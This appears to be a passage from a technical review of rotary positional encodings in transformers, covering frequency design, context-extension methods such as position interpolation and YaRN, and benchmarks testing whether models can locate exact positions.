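Formal languages are useful here because the right answer is always known and a model can't use familiar phrases to guess it. Training the models also takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it many times to see how much the results depend on chance. The theorems hold for models of any size, so adding layers or heads would not let a strictly periodic model check adjacent letters at every length.

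A small model's failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one training procedure did not find a solution. Larger models also space the frequencies very differently, since 64 pairs would fill the wide gaps that four pairs leave. The best base for these small models is therefore a poor guide to the best base for a language model.

The tests also measure accuracy at more than 12 times the training length, while developers usually train a language model on some texts near its full context length. Experiments on formal languages can show a limit on what attention can compute from position, but not how often that limit affects a language model, which can often find a token by its content instead.

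### Whole-number wavelengths

Resonance RoPE (2024) aims to help models handle longer texts. It keeps the usual range of frequencies but rounds each wavelength to the nearest whole number of tokens, so every pair repeats exactly. Jerad and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore applies to it directly. The steps remain equal, and the frequencies still form an approximate geometric series.

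With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, the first eight wavelengths become 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 17 tokens. The fastest pair then has six possible angles, all of which occur at the start of every text, so a longer text never produces a new angle in this pair.

With rounding, the fastest pair repeats exactly every six tokens, whereas in standard RoPE it only nearly repeats after six. This matters little if a head uses several pairs. The first two together repeat after 42 tokens and the first three after 168, but the first eight repeat only after about 2 million. The theorem's limit on looking back therefore has little effect within the context windows of current models. A wavelength of 6 also makes the even–odd test possible without a designer choosing it for the task, although a trained model might not learn to use it.

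### Random position numbers

In 2023, Ruoss and colleagues proposed randomised positional encodings, which make the steps between positions uneven. For a text of N tokens, the method draws N different position numbers at random from a larger range, 1 to L, and sorts them. It draws new numbers throughout training. The tokens keep their order and each pair of dimensions keeps its frequency, but the angle between neighbouring tokens varies along the text.

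If a text has 40 tokens and the range is 400, neighbouring tokens are on average almost 10 positions apart. Only a tenth of neighbouring pairs have consecutive positions, so a head tuned to a distance of exactly one would usually miss the previous token. A head can still attend most to the nearest earlier token, whatever its position.

Ruoss and colleagues found that the method helps models generalise to longer sequences, which they attribute to training on a wider range of distances. Barbero and colleagues propose another explanation: a model must give the same answer for many different sets of position numbers, so it learns to ignore exact distances and relies on the slowest pairs, which change least.

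Barbero and colleagues did not test their explanation. It is plausible for tasks where only token order matters. On such tasks, the model would improve by becoming less sensitive to exact offsets, so the improvement would not mean that it was better at telling distant neighbours apart.

### Stopping the slowest pairs

Barbero and colleagues trained models to test another change, p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the rotary pairs. Those pairs keep their original frequencies, but the geometric series ends early. A match in the unrotated pairs scores the same at every distance, as in current models that leave part of each head unrotated.

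They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, using sequences of 8,192 tokens and 10,000 training steps. Separate models learned from English Wikipedia and from FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The base was 10,000 except where the table gives another value. The perplexities on held-out text, where lower is better, were:

| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
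| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% of pairs | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest 25% of pairs | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Slowest 75% of pairs | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter of the pairs lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and by 0.01% on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues interpret this as support for removing the lowest frequencies. The results are stronger evidence that the slowest rotations are unnecessary at this length than that removing them helps, especially since Barbero and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

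The Wikipedia test may also have involved few long distances. The articles average about 3,200 characters, or perhaps 800 tokens. The slowest quarter of the pairs turn 0.001 radians per token or less, so none would turn a full radian over an average article. Stopping a pair that barely turns should have little effect. Barbero and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train with longer contexts, where they expect a larger benefit.

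The two smaller sets of fast and slow pairs are more informative about neighbouring positions. Rotating only the fastest quarter of pairs, with frequencies down to about 0.1 radians per token, recovered 83% of RoPE's advantage over NoPE on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2. Stopping that quarter's rotation barely changed perplexity, which fell slightly on Wikipedia and rose by 0.4% on FlanV2. Either the fastest quarter or the remaining pairs seem to give the model most of the positional information it needs to predict ordinary text.

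The two sets still differ. Without the fastest quarter, a pair with amplitude 10 has a neighbour gap of at most about 1, compared with 9.6 for the fastest pair in standard RoPE. A model could compensate with longer queries and keys, several pairs or the causal mask. A loss of exactness that affects only a few predictions could also leave perplexity almost unchanged.

### Too narrow a range in vision models

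In *Mind the Band*, Jin, Kim and Ye (2026) directly tested what happens when neighbouring positions look too similar in vision models, whose tokens are small square patches of an image. They trained models to draw a scene from a new camera angle and varied the ratio between the fastest and slowest frequencies. They measured accuracy in decibels (dB), where higher values mean a closer match to the true image.

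In a model with 25 million parameters and four frequencies per coordinate, accuracy was 25.42 dB when the fastest frequency was 3 times the slowest. It rose to 26.31 dB at a ratio of 27 and 26.44 dB at 243, then fell to 26.25 dB at 2,187. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.12 dB, except when the frequency range was extremely wide. At a ratio of 3, the fastest pair turned only about 0.07 radians per patch, so neighbouring patches had nearly the same rotation, and the images were blurred.

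The range also needs enough frequencies within it. When Jin and colleagues spread two frequencies over a ratio of 243, accuracy rose by 0.2 dB, compared with about 1 dB for four frequencies. Having too few frequencies also makes four-pair language models hard to compare with 64-pair ones.

An extremely wide frequency range, with a ratio of 177,147, cut RayRoPE's accuracy by about 2 dB in a larger model. Most of this loss came from how RayRoPE predicts the distance to each surface. Very fast pairs disrupted the training of those predictions, and blocking that part of the training signal recovered 90% to 93% of the lost accuracy. Two other methods lost at most 0.3 dB at the same ratio. Ranges that were too narrow harmed all three methods.

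The best frequencies do not transfer to text. RayRoPE worked well with top frequencies between 0.3 and 3 turns per patch, because a point seen by one camera can fall anywhere within a patch seen by another. Text positions are whole numbers, so a pair of dimensions that made one full turn per token would have the same angle at every position.

Jin and colleagues also found that spacing can distort comparisons between encodings. RayRoPE's default settings tie its frequency range to the size of each head. It matched the best competing encoding with 144-dimensional heads but was 1.2 dB behind with 48-dimensional heads. Much of that gap arose because the smaller heads reduced the frequency range from 243 to 3.

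Frequencies can also be evenly spaced instead of forming a geometric series. *MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025) included this option in models that coordinate teams of robots. With even spacing, every frequency is a multiple of the slowest one, so the whole encoding repeats at the distance where the slowest pair completes a turn. *MAST* set this distance to the width of the training area. A shorter distance would give two places far apart the same encoding, while a longer one would include positions absent from training.

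Even spacing is much less suitable for long texts. If 64 evenly spaced pairs had to cover 131,072 tokens without repeating, the fastest would turn only about 0.003 radians per token. A geometric series can cover the same distance and still include a pair that turns 1 radian per token.

### Learned frequencies

A model can also learn its frequencies during training. RoPE-Mixed, a method for images, learns how fast each pair of dimensions rotates as a patch moves horizontally and vertically. *nD-RoPE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with fixed frequencies and found that the learned frequencies, which started at several scales, could collapse into irregular clusters at the low end.

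Their own method fixes the frequencies in a geometric series and arranges their directions symmetrically. In an image, each speed has three directions, 120 degrees apart, so the encoding does not favour rows and columns. They trained image classifiers from scratch at 224 × 224 pixels and tested them on larger versions of the images. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Encoding | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,024 pixels | 1,024 pixels with YaRN |
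|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position table | 80.5 | 77.6 | 51.0 | – |
| RoPE, rows and columns separate | 80.9 | 78.3 | 20.6 | 48.0 |
| RoPE-Mixed, learned frequencies | 80.9 | 80.9 | 16.6 | 43.5 |
| nD-RoPE, fixed directions | 81.1 | 80.8 | 35.5 | 68.5 |

The choice of position encoding makes little difference at the training size. Learned frequencies help at twice that size but do worst at 1,024 pixels. The plain position table does best there, unless YaRN is used to slow the rotation of the rotary pairs. A frequency list that suits the training images can therefore work poorly on much larger ones. The collapse may contribute to this, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because nD-RoPE also changes the directions.

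In Su's experiment with text, by contrast, training hardly changed the frequencies from their usual values. A 224-pixel image has only 14 patches along each side in these models, so keeping a wide range of frequencies has little benefit.

Li and colleagues also varied the base in models that label parts of three-dimensional objects. A base of 100 did better than 2, 10,000 or 1 million. Their theory predicts an upper limit of about 207 for these models, because they have only 16 speeds and a higher base would space them too far apart. In one dimension with 64 pairs, the same formula gives a limit of e⁶⁴, so it would not restrict the base of an ordinary language model.

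### Reallocating frequencies in video

Video models have to divide their rotary pairs between time, horizontal position and vertical position. Qwen2-VL uses the fastest 16 of its 64 pairs for time. *VideoRoPE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes distant frames look alike, and gives time the slowest 16 pairs instead. This change reassigns the frequencies among the three axes without altering their values.

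With Qwen2's base of 1 million, the slowest time pair in the original arrangement repeats after about 160 steps, while even the fastest time pair in VideoRoPE takes about 200,000. Pairs this slow could hardly distinguish neighbouring frames by themselves. But VideoRoPE also advances the horizontal and vertical position numbers with each frame, so the fast pairs still turn as time passes.

Wei and colleagues tested the arrangement by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, so their results are weaker evidence about training from scratch. The fine-tuned models had to find one image in a long video. Accuracy rose from 78.7% with Qwen2-VL's arrangement to 91.1% with VideoRoPE. On a harder version with similar images as distractors, it rose from 74.7% to 87.1%.

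VideoRoPE and the original arrangement both lose exactly 4 points of accuracy when distractors appear. Wei and colleagues attribute VideoRoPE's improvement to fewer near-repeats between distant frames, but if that were the main reason, VideoRoPE should lose less than the original.

VideoRoPE also combines several changes. On two tests of long-video understanding at 64K tokens, encoding time in the slowly rotating pairs added 2.0 and 0.5 points. Changing the step size between frames added another 1.7 and 2.3 points. The step size therefore mattered about as much as the choice of frequencies on the first test and considerably more on the second.

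## Changing the frequencies of a trained model

Developers usually pretrain a language model on fairly short texts and extend its context window afterwards. If they feed it longer texts without changing the frequencies, the slow rotary pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. Most extension methods avoid this by slowing some or all of the pairs. But a slower pair rotates less from one token to the next, and the model's queries and keys have adapted to the old speeds.

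### Dividing every position

Meta's original LLaMA models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, found that the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on books rose from 7.2 to over 1,000 when the texts were longer. The model failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was only 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900. This is surprising because RoPE scores depend on the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions, and the model had seen a distance of 100 many times. Chen and colleagues suggest that keys more than 2,048 tokens away cause these failures, because their scores can become large enough to dominate the softmax.

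Their solution, position interpolation, divides every position by s, the ratio of the new context length to the old one. Extending the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens makes s equal to 8, so positions 5,000 and 5,001 become 625 and 625.125. Dividing every pair's frequency by 8 has the same effect. No distance now exceeds the old maximum, but neighbouring positions are only an eighth of a step apart.

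Dividing the fastest pair's frequency by 8 makes it turn 0.125 radians per token instead of 1. For a head that uses only this pair, the score gap between its target and the next token falls from 1 − cos(1), or 0.46 of the score scale, to 1 − cos(0.125), or about 0.008. At a scale of 5, the target's attention weight drops from ten times its neighbour's to 1.04 times. Restoring the tenfold ratio would take a scale of about 295.

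When every rotary frequency is divided by 8, the fastest pair turns 1/8 of a radian per position instead of one radian. The gap between its cosine values at offsets 0 and 1 shrinks by a factor of 59, close to 8², because a cosine is nearly flat at its peak. Where the cosine is steepest, the gap between values one position apart falls only from 0.96 to 0.125. With 64 equally weighted, aligned pairs and a base of 10,000, the drop in similarity from offset 0 to offset 1 shrinks from 0.0298 to 0.0005.

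Learned offsets also stretch, so a head that peaked one token back now peaks eight tokens back. With a scale of 5, it gives that token six times the weight of the token one back. Further training can correct the offset by rotating the queries. Restoring the original score gap between the peak and its neighbors is harder, because the queries and keys would each have to be almost eight times as long, or the head would have to use the steep part of the wave.

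Chen and colleagues prove that interpolation is stable, meaning that a score at a new, in-between distance stays close to the straight line between the scores at the old distances on either side. For 64 pairs with amplitude 1 (ignoring the division by √d), they bound the departure from that line at 0.43. The true maximum is about 0.49, so the published constant is slightly too small, but either figure is tiny compared with a maximum score of 64. The same property makes neighbouring positions hard to tell apart, because the change in score that used to occur over one step is now spread over eight.

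Without further training, the interpolated 7B model had a perplexity of 16 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 200 training steps, its perplexity at both lengths was about 7.1, slightly better than the original model's at 2,048 tokens. Training on longer texts without interpolation worked far less well. After 10,000 steps, the maximum distance at which the model could find a hidden number had increased from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560.

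The extended models did worse on short texts. Chen and colleagues tested the 7B model within its original 2,048 tokens on yes–no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), school reading tests (RACE-M) and ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande). The percentages of correct answers were:

| Context after extension | s | BoolQ | PIQA | RACE-M | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
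| 2,048 (original) | 1 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 55.7 | 69.6 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 53.8 | 69.0 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 53.3 | 67.8 |
| 32,768 | 16 | 64.7 | 77.2 | 50.1 | 66.9 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ scores drop most because the task may require close attention to word order in a short passage. The scores fall steadily as s increases, which fits this explanation, and at s = 16 the model does hardly better than one that always answers yes, which scores about 62%. But they did not test word order directly, and the training text also matters. At s = 4, training on a different collection of text gave a BoolQ score of 75.5, recovering most of the loss.

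### Sparing the fast pairs

The pseudonymous Reddit user bloc97 proposed in 2023 that developers slow the slow pairs more than the fast ones. The method's name, NTK-aware scaling, refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. According to this theory, networks have trouble learning fine detail if their inputs lack fast-changing components. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) give the formula in *YaRN*. It amounts to a change of base:

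new base = base · s^(d/(d − 2))

With 128 dimensions and s = 8, a base of 10,000 becomes about 82,700. The fastest pair keeps its speed, pair 32 slows by a factor of 2.9, and the slowest pair slows by a factor of exactly 8. Some pairs still turn slightly beyond the angles seen in training, so developers have to set s higher than the intended extension and find a good value by trial.

A refinement, NTK-by-parts, sorts the pairs by r, the number of turns each makes within the original context. Pairs with r below 1 have never completed a circle, so longer texts would take them to new angles, and the method divides their frequencies by s. It leaves pairs with r above 32 alone, because Peng and colleagues consider them crucial for telling the order of nearby tokens. In between, it blends the two:

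new θ = (1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ, with γ = (r − 1)/31

In Llama 2, which has a context of 4,096 tokens, this method leaves the fastest 21 pairs unchanged, slows the slowest 18 by the full factor s, and slows the other 25 by intermediate amounts. YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 · ln s + 1)². For s = 8 this multiplier is 1.46, so all differences between scores grow by almost half, including those between neighbouring positions. Peng and colleagues chose the formula by finding which multipliers gave the lowest perplexity.

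For s = 8 and Llama 2's frequencies, the methods compare as follows, leaving out YaRN's extra factor:

| Method | Fastest pair (radians per token) | Pair 32 | Slowest pair slowed by | First step of similarity curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.0298 |
| Position interpolation | 0.125 | 0.0013 | 8 | 0.0005 |
| NTK-aware | 1 | 0.0035 | 8 | 0.0250 |
| NTK-by-parts, YaRN | 1 | 0.0028 | 8 | 0.0298 |

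All three methods slow the slowest pair equally, but only position interpolation gives up most of the separation between neighbours.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods by extending LLaMA 7B's context window from 2K to 32K tokens, training for 400 steps with each method. They then tested the models on short tasks: science questions (ARC-Challenge), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and exam questions (MMLU).

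| Method, s = 16 | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 |
| Position interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 |
| NTK-aware | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 |
| NTK-by-parts | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 |
| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Position interpolation did worst on all three, and its MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. These results are better evidence than the BoolQ results because the models had the same training, but they don't prove that difficulty telling neighbouring positions apart caused the low scores. Interpolation changes the frequency of every pair, so the model has more to relearn, and 400 steps may not be enough.

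Peng and colleagues also report that earlier models with position interpolation began to degrade beyond about s = 8, even after fine-tuning. Results from Chen and colleagues partly support this. At s = 16, perplexity on books kept falling up to 32,768 tokens, but on mathematical papers it rose from 2.24 at 16,384 tokens to 2.48 at 32,768.

Dynamic scaling also protects short texts, by changing s as the text grows. It keeps s at 1 until the text exceeds the original context length, then raises s in proportion to the text's length. The software has to store keys before rotating them, because every new value of s changes the angles of all earlier tokens.

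### What current models do

These experiments used models with a base of 10,000 and contexts of 2K or 4K tokens. Developers now usually raise the base and train on longer texts as well, but the rescaling rules remain in use. Mo and colleagues list position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN among current methods.

Llama 3.1 uses the NTK-by-parts formula with s = 8 and thresholds of 1 and 4 turns instead of 1 and 32. It leaves 29 of its 64 pairs unchanged, those with wavelengths below 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 uses YaRN for distant text, and Qwen3.6 offers it as an option.

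Gemma 3 is the exception. It slows all pairs by a factor of 8, as in the worked example, but only in its global layers, which make up one layer in six. The local layers, which attend to the latest 1,024 tokens, keep the original speeds, so the model still has fast pairs for telling nearby tokens apart.

### When stretching suits the task

Position interpolation would not make positions harder to tell apart if all distances in a longer text grew in proportion to its length. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie prove this for their measure of contrast, the average of 1 − cos(Dθ) over the distances D that matter to a task. If each useful distance grows from D to sD and each frequency falls from θ to θ/s, their product stays the same, and so does the contrast.

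They argue that natural language roughly meets this condition. To test this, they trained tokenisers with different vocabulary sizes, since a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. They then measured how much information one token gives about another at each distance. The resulting curves had similar shapes for all the tokenisers.

This helps explain why interpolated models predict ordinary text well, but that test averages over many kinds of dependency. Changing the vocabulary also probably stretches a text by much less than a factor of 8 or 16, and some distances don't stretch at all. An adjective stands next to its noun in both novels and emails, so a head that links adjectives to nouns needs the same offset in each. Distances within the arithmetic problems on which the interpolated Llama 2 lost accuracy don't stretch either.

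### Giving distant tokens the same position

Self-Extend, which Hongye Jin and colleagues proposed in January 2024, keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and gives up precision only at a distance. It needs no further training. Within a window of W tokens, attention works as usual. Beyond the window, the method divides each position by a group size G and rounds down, so that G consecutive tokens share a position. It then shifts the distant positions so that they continue from the edge of the window. A model trained on L tokens can handle

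(L − W) · G + W

tokens without meeting a new distance. For Llama 2, with L = 4,096, W = 1,024 and G = 8, this gives 25,600.

For a distant query, the rotation doesn't encode order within a group, so two tokens in the same group with identical keys get exactly the same score. Position interpolation would leave a small difference between their scores. If models relied on rotation to tell adjacent tokens apart at long range, Self-Extend should seriously damage their performance.

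Jin and colleagues found that models could still retrieve a passkey, a random number hidden in a long filler text, well beyond their training length. All the digits of a five-digit number can fall in one group, yet the model has to copy them in order. The model can still get the order right through induction, because previous-token heads work as usual within the exact local window.

The result suggests that models seldom need rotation to distinguish positions one token apart at long range, at least for retrieval. However, finding a passkey is an easy test because nothing else in the text resembles it. The design of DeepSeek-V4, a current model, relies on a similar assumption, but the model is trained with merged tokens from the start.

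### Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs

Another kind of edit keeps the frequencies fixed but changes how much the fast pairs add to the score. Wu, Du and Peng tried this in September 2026 on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their theorem describes a trade-off between stable preferences between tokens and sensitivity to neighbouring positions, so they expected some tasks to benefit from increasing the fast pairs' contribution and others from reducing it.

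They used a tool called RoPE Profiler to rank the 49 task settings, and chose the edits from that ranking. In the half where semantic reversal ranked as the greater weakness, they weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation, and in the other half they strengthened the fast pairs. To multiply the fast pairs' contribution by α, they multiplied those coordinates of both the query and the key by √α. They first edited the 5% of heads whose share of fast pairs varied most between tasks (58 heads in Qwen and 52 in Llama).

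Each setting had three candidate edits. If none helped, it had four more, this time on 10% of heads. The best candidate beat the unedited model in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen (63%) and 32 of 49 for Llama (65%). The largest gains were 20 and 25 percentage points.

These figures overstate the benefit, because Wu, Du and Peng chose the best candidate and measured its gain on the same examples, and did not check it on new ones. Suppose an edit with no real effect has a 30% chance of beating the original by luck. The best of three such edits, if independent, would beat it 66% of the time, and the best of seven 92%. Similar edits tend to succeed or fail together, so the real rates would be lower, but luck alone could produce many of the gains.

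The largest gains also come from very small tests. Qwen's 20-point gain came from answering 6 of 25 questions correctly instead of 1, on a task that involved counting the objects a person holds. Llama's 25-point gain came from answering 3 of 12 correctly instead of 0, on a task that involved finding the element next to a given one. Llama got those 3 correct answers at α = 1.75, but only one at α = 1.5 and one at α = 2.

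A test with 150 questions, in which the models had to recall a topic from a long conversation, gives somewhat firmer evidence. Strengthening the fast pairs raised Qwen's accuracy from 58% to between 65% and 66% at all three strengths. Llama's accuracy rose from 74% to 80% at α = 1.5 but fell to 35% at α = 2 and to zero at α = 2.5. Llama's score on basic question answering also fell from 97.5% to zero at α = 2.5, although the edit changed only about one head in twenty.

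The most relevant results for neighbouring positions are those for Qwen on adjacent elements. The profiler had ranked semantic reversal as the greater weakness there, so Wu, Du and Peng weakened the fast pairs. The numbers of correct answers out of 12, with edits to 5% of heads, were:

| Input length | Unedited | Rotation stopped | Fast pairs removed | Fast pairs halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3K tokens | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
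| 6K tokens | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 13K tokens | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total over the three lengths fell from 11 to 4 or 5 out of 36. None of the edits to 10% of heads beat the original either. The same kinds of edit improved many other tasks, so general damage probably didn't cause the drop. The samples are small, but they suggest that these heads' fast pairs help find adjacent elements, and that the profiler recommended the wrong edit for this task.

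It is less clear which of those pairs matter. For the interventions, Wu, Du and Peng counted a Qwen pair as fast if it turned at least 5.15 radians over the prompt, which is less than one full circle. In a prompt of 16,384 tokens, 38 of the 64 pairs meet this threshold, but only 11 of them turn at least 0.1 radians per token. The edits therefore changed many pairs that hardly distinguish neighbouring positions. Wu, Du and Peng also report no results for the opposite edit in each setting, so the experiment can't show whether the diagnosis led to the better direction.

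### Removing the rotation

DroPE, which Gelberg and colleagues introduced in December 2025, removes RoPE from a pretrained model, then briefly trains the model further at its original context length so that it can adapt. Gelberg and colleagues argue that positional embeddings mainly help a model learn faster during pretraining, and that it can do without them afterwards. In their experiments, the adapted models kept their abilities on short texts and handled longer texts better than models with rescaled RoPE, even though they had not been trained on long texts.

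DroPE is the limit of position interpolation as the scaling factor s goes to infinity. The pairs of dimensions no longer rotate, so no distance can produce an angle the model didn't see in training, but the rotary neighbour gap is also zero. During further training, previous-token heads have to learn to find the previous token using the causal mask, much as they do in a model that never had a positional signal.

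Kimi K3 also uses no rotation, but its KDA layers encode token order, whereas an ordinary transformer after DroPE gets order information only from the mask. That information weakens as the text gets longer, so DroPE is unlikely to help with tasks that depend on exact distant positions.

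## Tests that ask models for exact positions

The proofs by Du and colleagues depend only on the length of a text, so they imply that exact positions become harder to find as a text grows. Most long-text benchmarks cannot test this, because they let a model find the answer by its content. Tasks that ask for the nth item of a list, an item's neighbour or an exact copy come closer to testing it. Models often fail these tasks, even with lists far too short for RoPE's long-range limits to matter.

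### Finding an item in a short list

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, tested models on lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. Each prompt included three solved examples, and in the main tests the models had to answer without written reasoning. The percentages of correct answers for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 were:

| Question | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
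|---|---|---|
| How many items are there? | 78 | 100 |
| Which item is nth from the start (of 20)? | 23 | 84 |
| Which item is nth from the end (of 20)? | 6 | 16 |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time with 20 items. Closed models also did worse on backward questions than on forward ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last of four letters wrong 27% of the time.

Distance is an unlikely cause. Twenty letters take up only a few dozen tokens, and at that range the fast rotary pairs easily separate neighbours. RoPE should even make the backward question easier. The list comes last in the four-letter prompt, so the second-to-last letter is always the same number of tokens before the answer, while the distance to the second letter from the start depends on the length of the list.

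Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model numbers the items as it reads them, which is enough for forward questions. A backward question requires subtracting an item's number from the length of the list. They speculate that RoPE makes this hard because it doesn't add position information to the value vectors. But if the items' vectors already contain the running count, later layers could in principle do the subtraction, whichever encoding the model uses.

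On backward questions, Qwen3.5-4B gave the same few answers whichever position the question asked for. These errors don't look like the result of confusing neighbouring positions, which would make most wrong answers off by one or two.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on position questions with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves RoPE unchanged. On a separate test of Python list expressions, accuracy rose from 32% to 71%. For expressions that count from the end of the list, it rose from 17% to 71%. RoPE had therefore already supplied enough information to answer many of the questions that the original model got wrong.

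### Neighbours and fixed offsets

Tests of adjacent items in longer texts are scarce and small. In the test by Wu, Du and Peng, the unedited Qwen3-8B's score fell from 6 out of 12 at 3K tokens to 2 out of 12 at 13K, but a gap at least that large would occur in about one in five such comparisons even if length made no difference. The task also has two steps, finding the target and then moving to its neighbour, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

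*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tests whether a model can find a token by position alone. A model with one layer and one head reads a sequence of random tokens, so that content gives no clue, and has to return the token a fixed number of places before the last. The paper compares RoPE with a learned position table in this model, using sequences longer than those in training. As the title indicates, the learned rule works on these longer sequences with RoPE but not with the table. This is expected, since a table has no trained rows beyond the training length.

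### Copying a string exactly

Copying is harder for RoPE because the offset changes with the length of the string. Suppose a prompt contains a string of n tokens, then a separator of b tokens, then the copy. The source of the next token to be copied always lies

n + b − 1

tokens back. A head with a fixed offset can therefore copy strings of one length only.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with RoPE can copy every string of up to five zeros and ones. Although RoPE makes exact copying harder to learn, they also prove that two layers are enough to copy much longer strings, because the first layer can work out each token's position relative to the separator.

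A model can also copy by induction, matching the last few tokens it wrote against the original string. In a random string of 1,000 zeros and ones, a given run of 10 symbols appears about one more time by chance, and a run of 20 almost never does. The method works well on varied text but badly on repetitive text.

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of 128 to about 4,100 symbols, and on lists of 200 to 500 numbers that the models had to rewrite as Python lists. All three made mistakes on many inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%.

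Accuracy on whole strings drops with length even if no single token gets harder to copy, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a model that copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.93% copies a 1,000-token string without error about half the time, and a 2,000-token string about a quarter of the time.

A second test avoids this problem by keeping the length at 1,000. Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipped some symbols at random. All three models did worse when more blocks stayed intact. In a perfectly repeating string, matching the wrong block still gives the right next symbol, so the likely mistakes are missing a rare flipped symbol or stopping after the wrong number of blocks, both of which are failures to track position in the string.

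It is harder to show that RoPE caused these errors. OpenAI and Google don't publish which positional encodings these models use, and DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens older than the most recent 128, which could by itself impair copying.

Wen and colleagues provide better evidence from small models, because they compared encodings on the same task. They trained one-layer and 12-layer models to copy strings of 1 to 100 symbols. Models with RoPE, NoPE, a distance penalty or a mix of RoPE and NoPE failed on longer strings. The encoding Wen and colleagues designed, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a line number and a place within its line, and rotates half of each head by the line number and half by the place. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, each copied token has the same place in its line as its source, or differs from it by a constant number of places. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied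 perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length.

With 2D-RoPE, which uses the same kind of rotation as RoPE, one layer picked the right place out of roughly 100,000. Rotation can evidently mark an exact position in a long text if the target always lies at the same offset, at least in a small model trained only for this task.

The advantage persisted in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that Wen and colleagues pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on copying. But 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage when a different separator replaced the line breaks, while a variant that learns where rows begin kept it.

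### Order and counting in very long inputs

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models on inputs of up to 512K tokens. The leading models had nearly perfect scores on tasks that only require finding a fact. On three tasks that require following a long series of changes, such as swaps of cups with balls under them, these models often did no better than simple guessing strategies. In another task, the model has to find the one adjacent pair that is out of order in a series of code changes.

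These tasks depend on order, but they require much more than telling positions apart. A model that located every swap would still have to apply them all in sequence, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong. The conflicting code changes also edit the same lines, so a model can look for them by content.

Models can score lower on harder tasks even when the length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128K tokens and made them harder in other ways. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several easier versions, but performance collapsed as the difficulty rose. Developers have released stronger models since both sets of tests, so the scores may be out of date.

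Models also make mistakes when counting items in long texts, even though counting doesn't require order. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a Gemma model on counting items in texts of 1K to 100K tokens, with 30 trials per setting. With 20 items and no written reasoning, Gemma was right in 0 trials at 5K tokens, 21 at 8K, and 0 at 15K. The cause is unknown, but a positional signal that steadily weakened with length would not produce this pattern.

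### Other explanations for failures in long texts

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested models' ability to find information separately from their ability to use it. They gave five models mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks with added text. Even when the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew. It fell by a similar amount when the relevant information came immediately before the question.

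Trouble resolving distant positions can't account for the drop in the second result, because the evidence is next to the question. The distances between them are as short as in a short prompt, and RoPE gives the same scores for the same query and key. A benchmark score that falls with length is therefore poor evidence of positional failure unless the test includes a control of this kind.

Competition for attention is another possible cause. To receive half the attention weight, a key must outscore its competitors by 6.9 if there are 1,000 equal ones, and by about 11.5 if there are 100,000. A head can therefore lose its target in a long text even if the positional signal is just as clear. Competitors that resemble the target are worse than random ones. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that distractors reduce retrieval most for numbers and repetitive facts, and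 most tests of exact position consist of such material.

Training data probably matters too. Li lists the distances between related words in the training text as one limit on how much context a model can use, and Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie found that those distances affect which frequencies a model uses.

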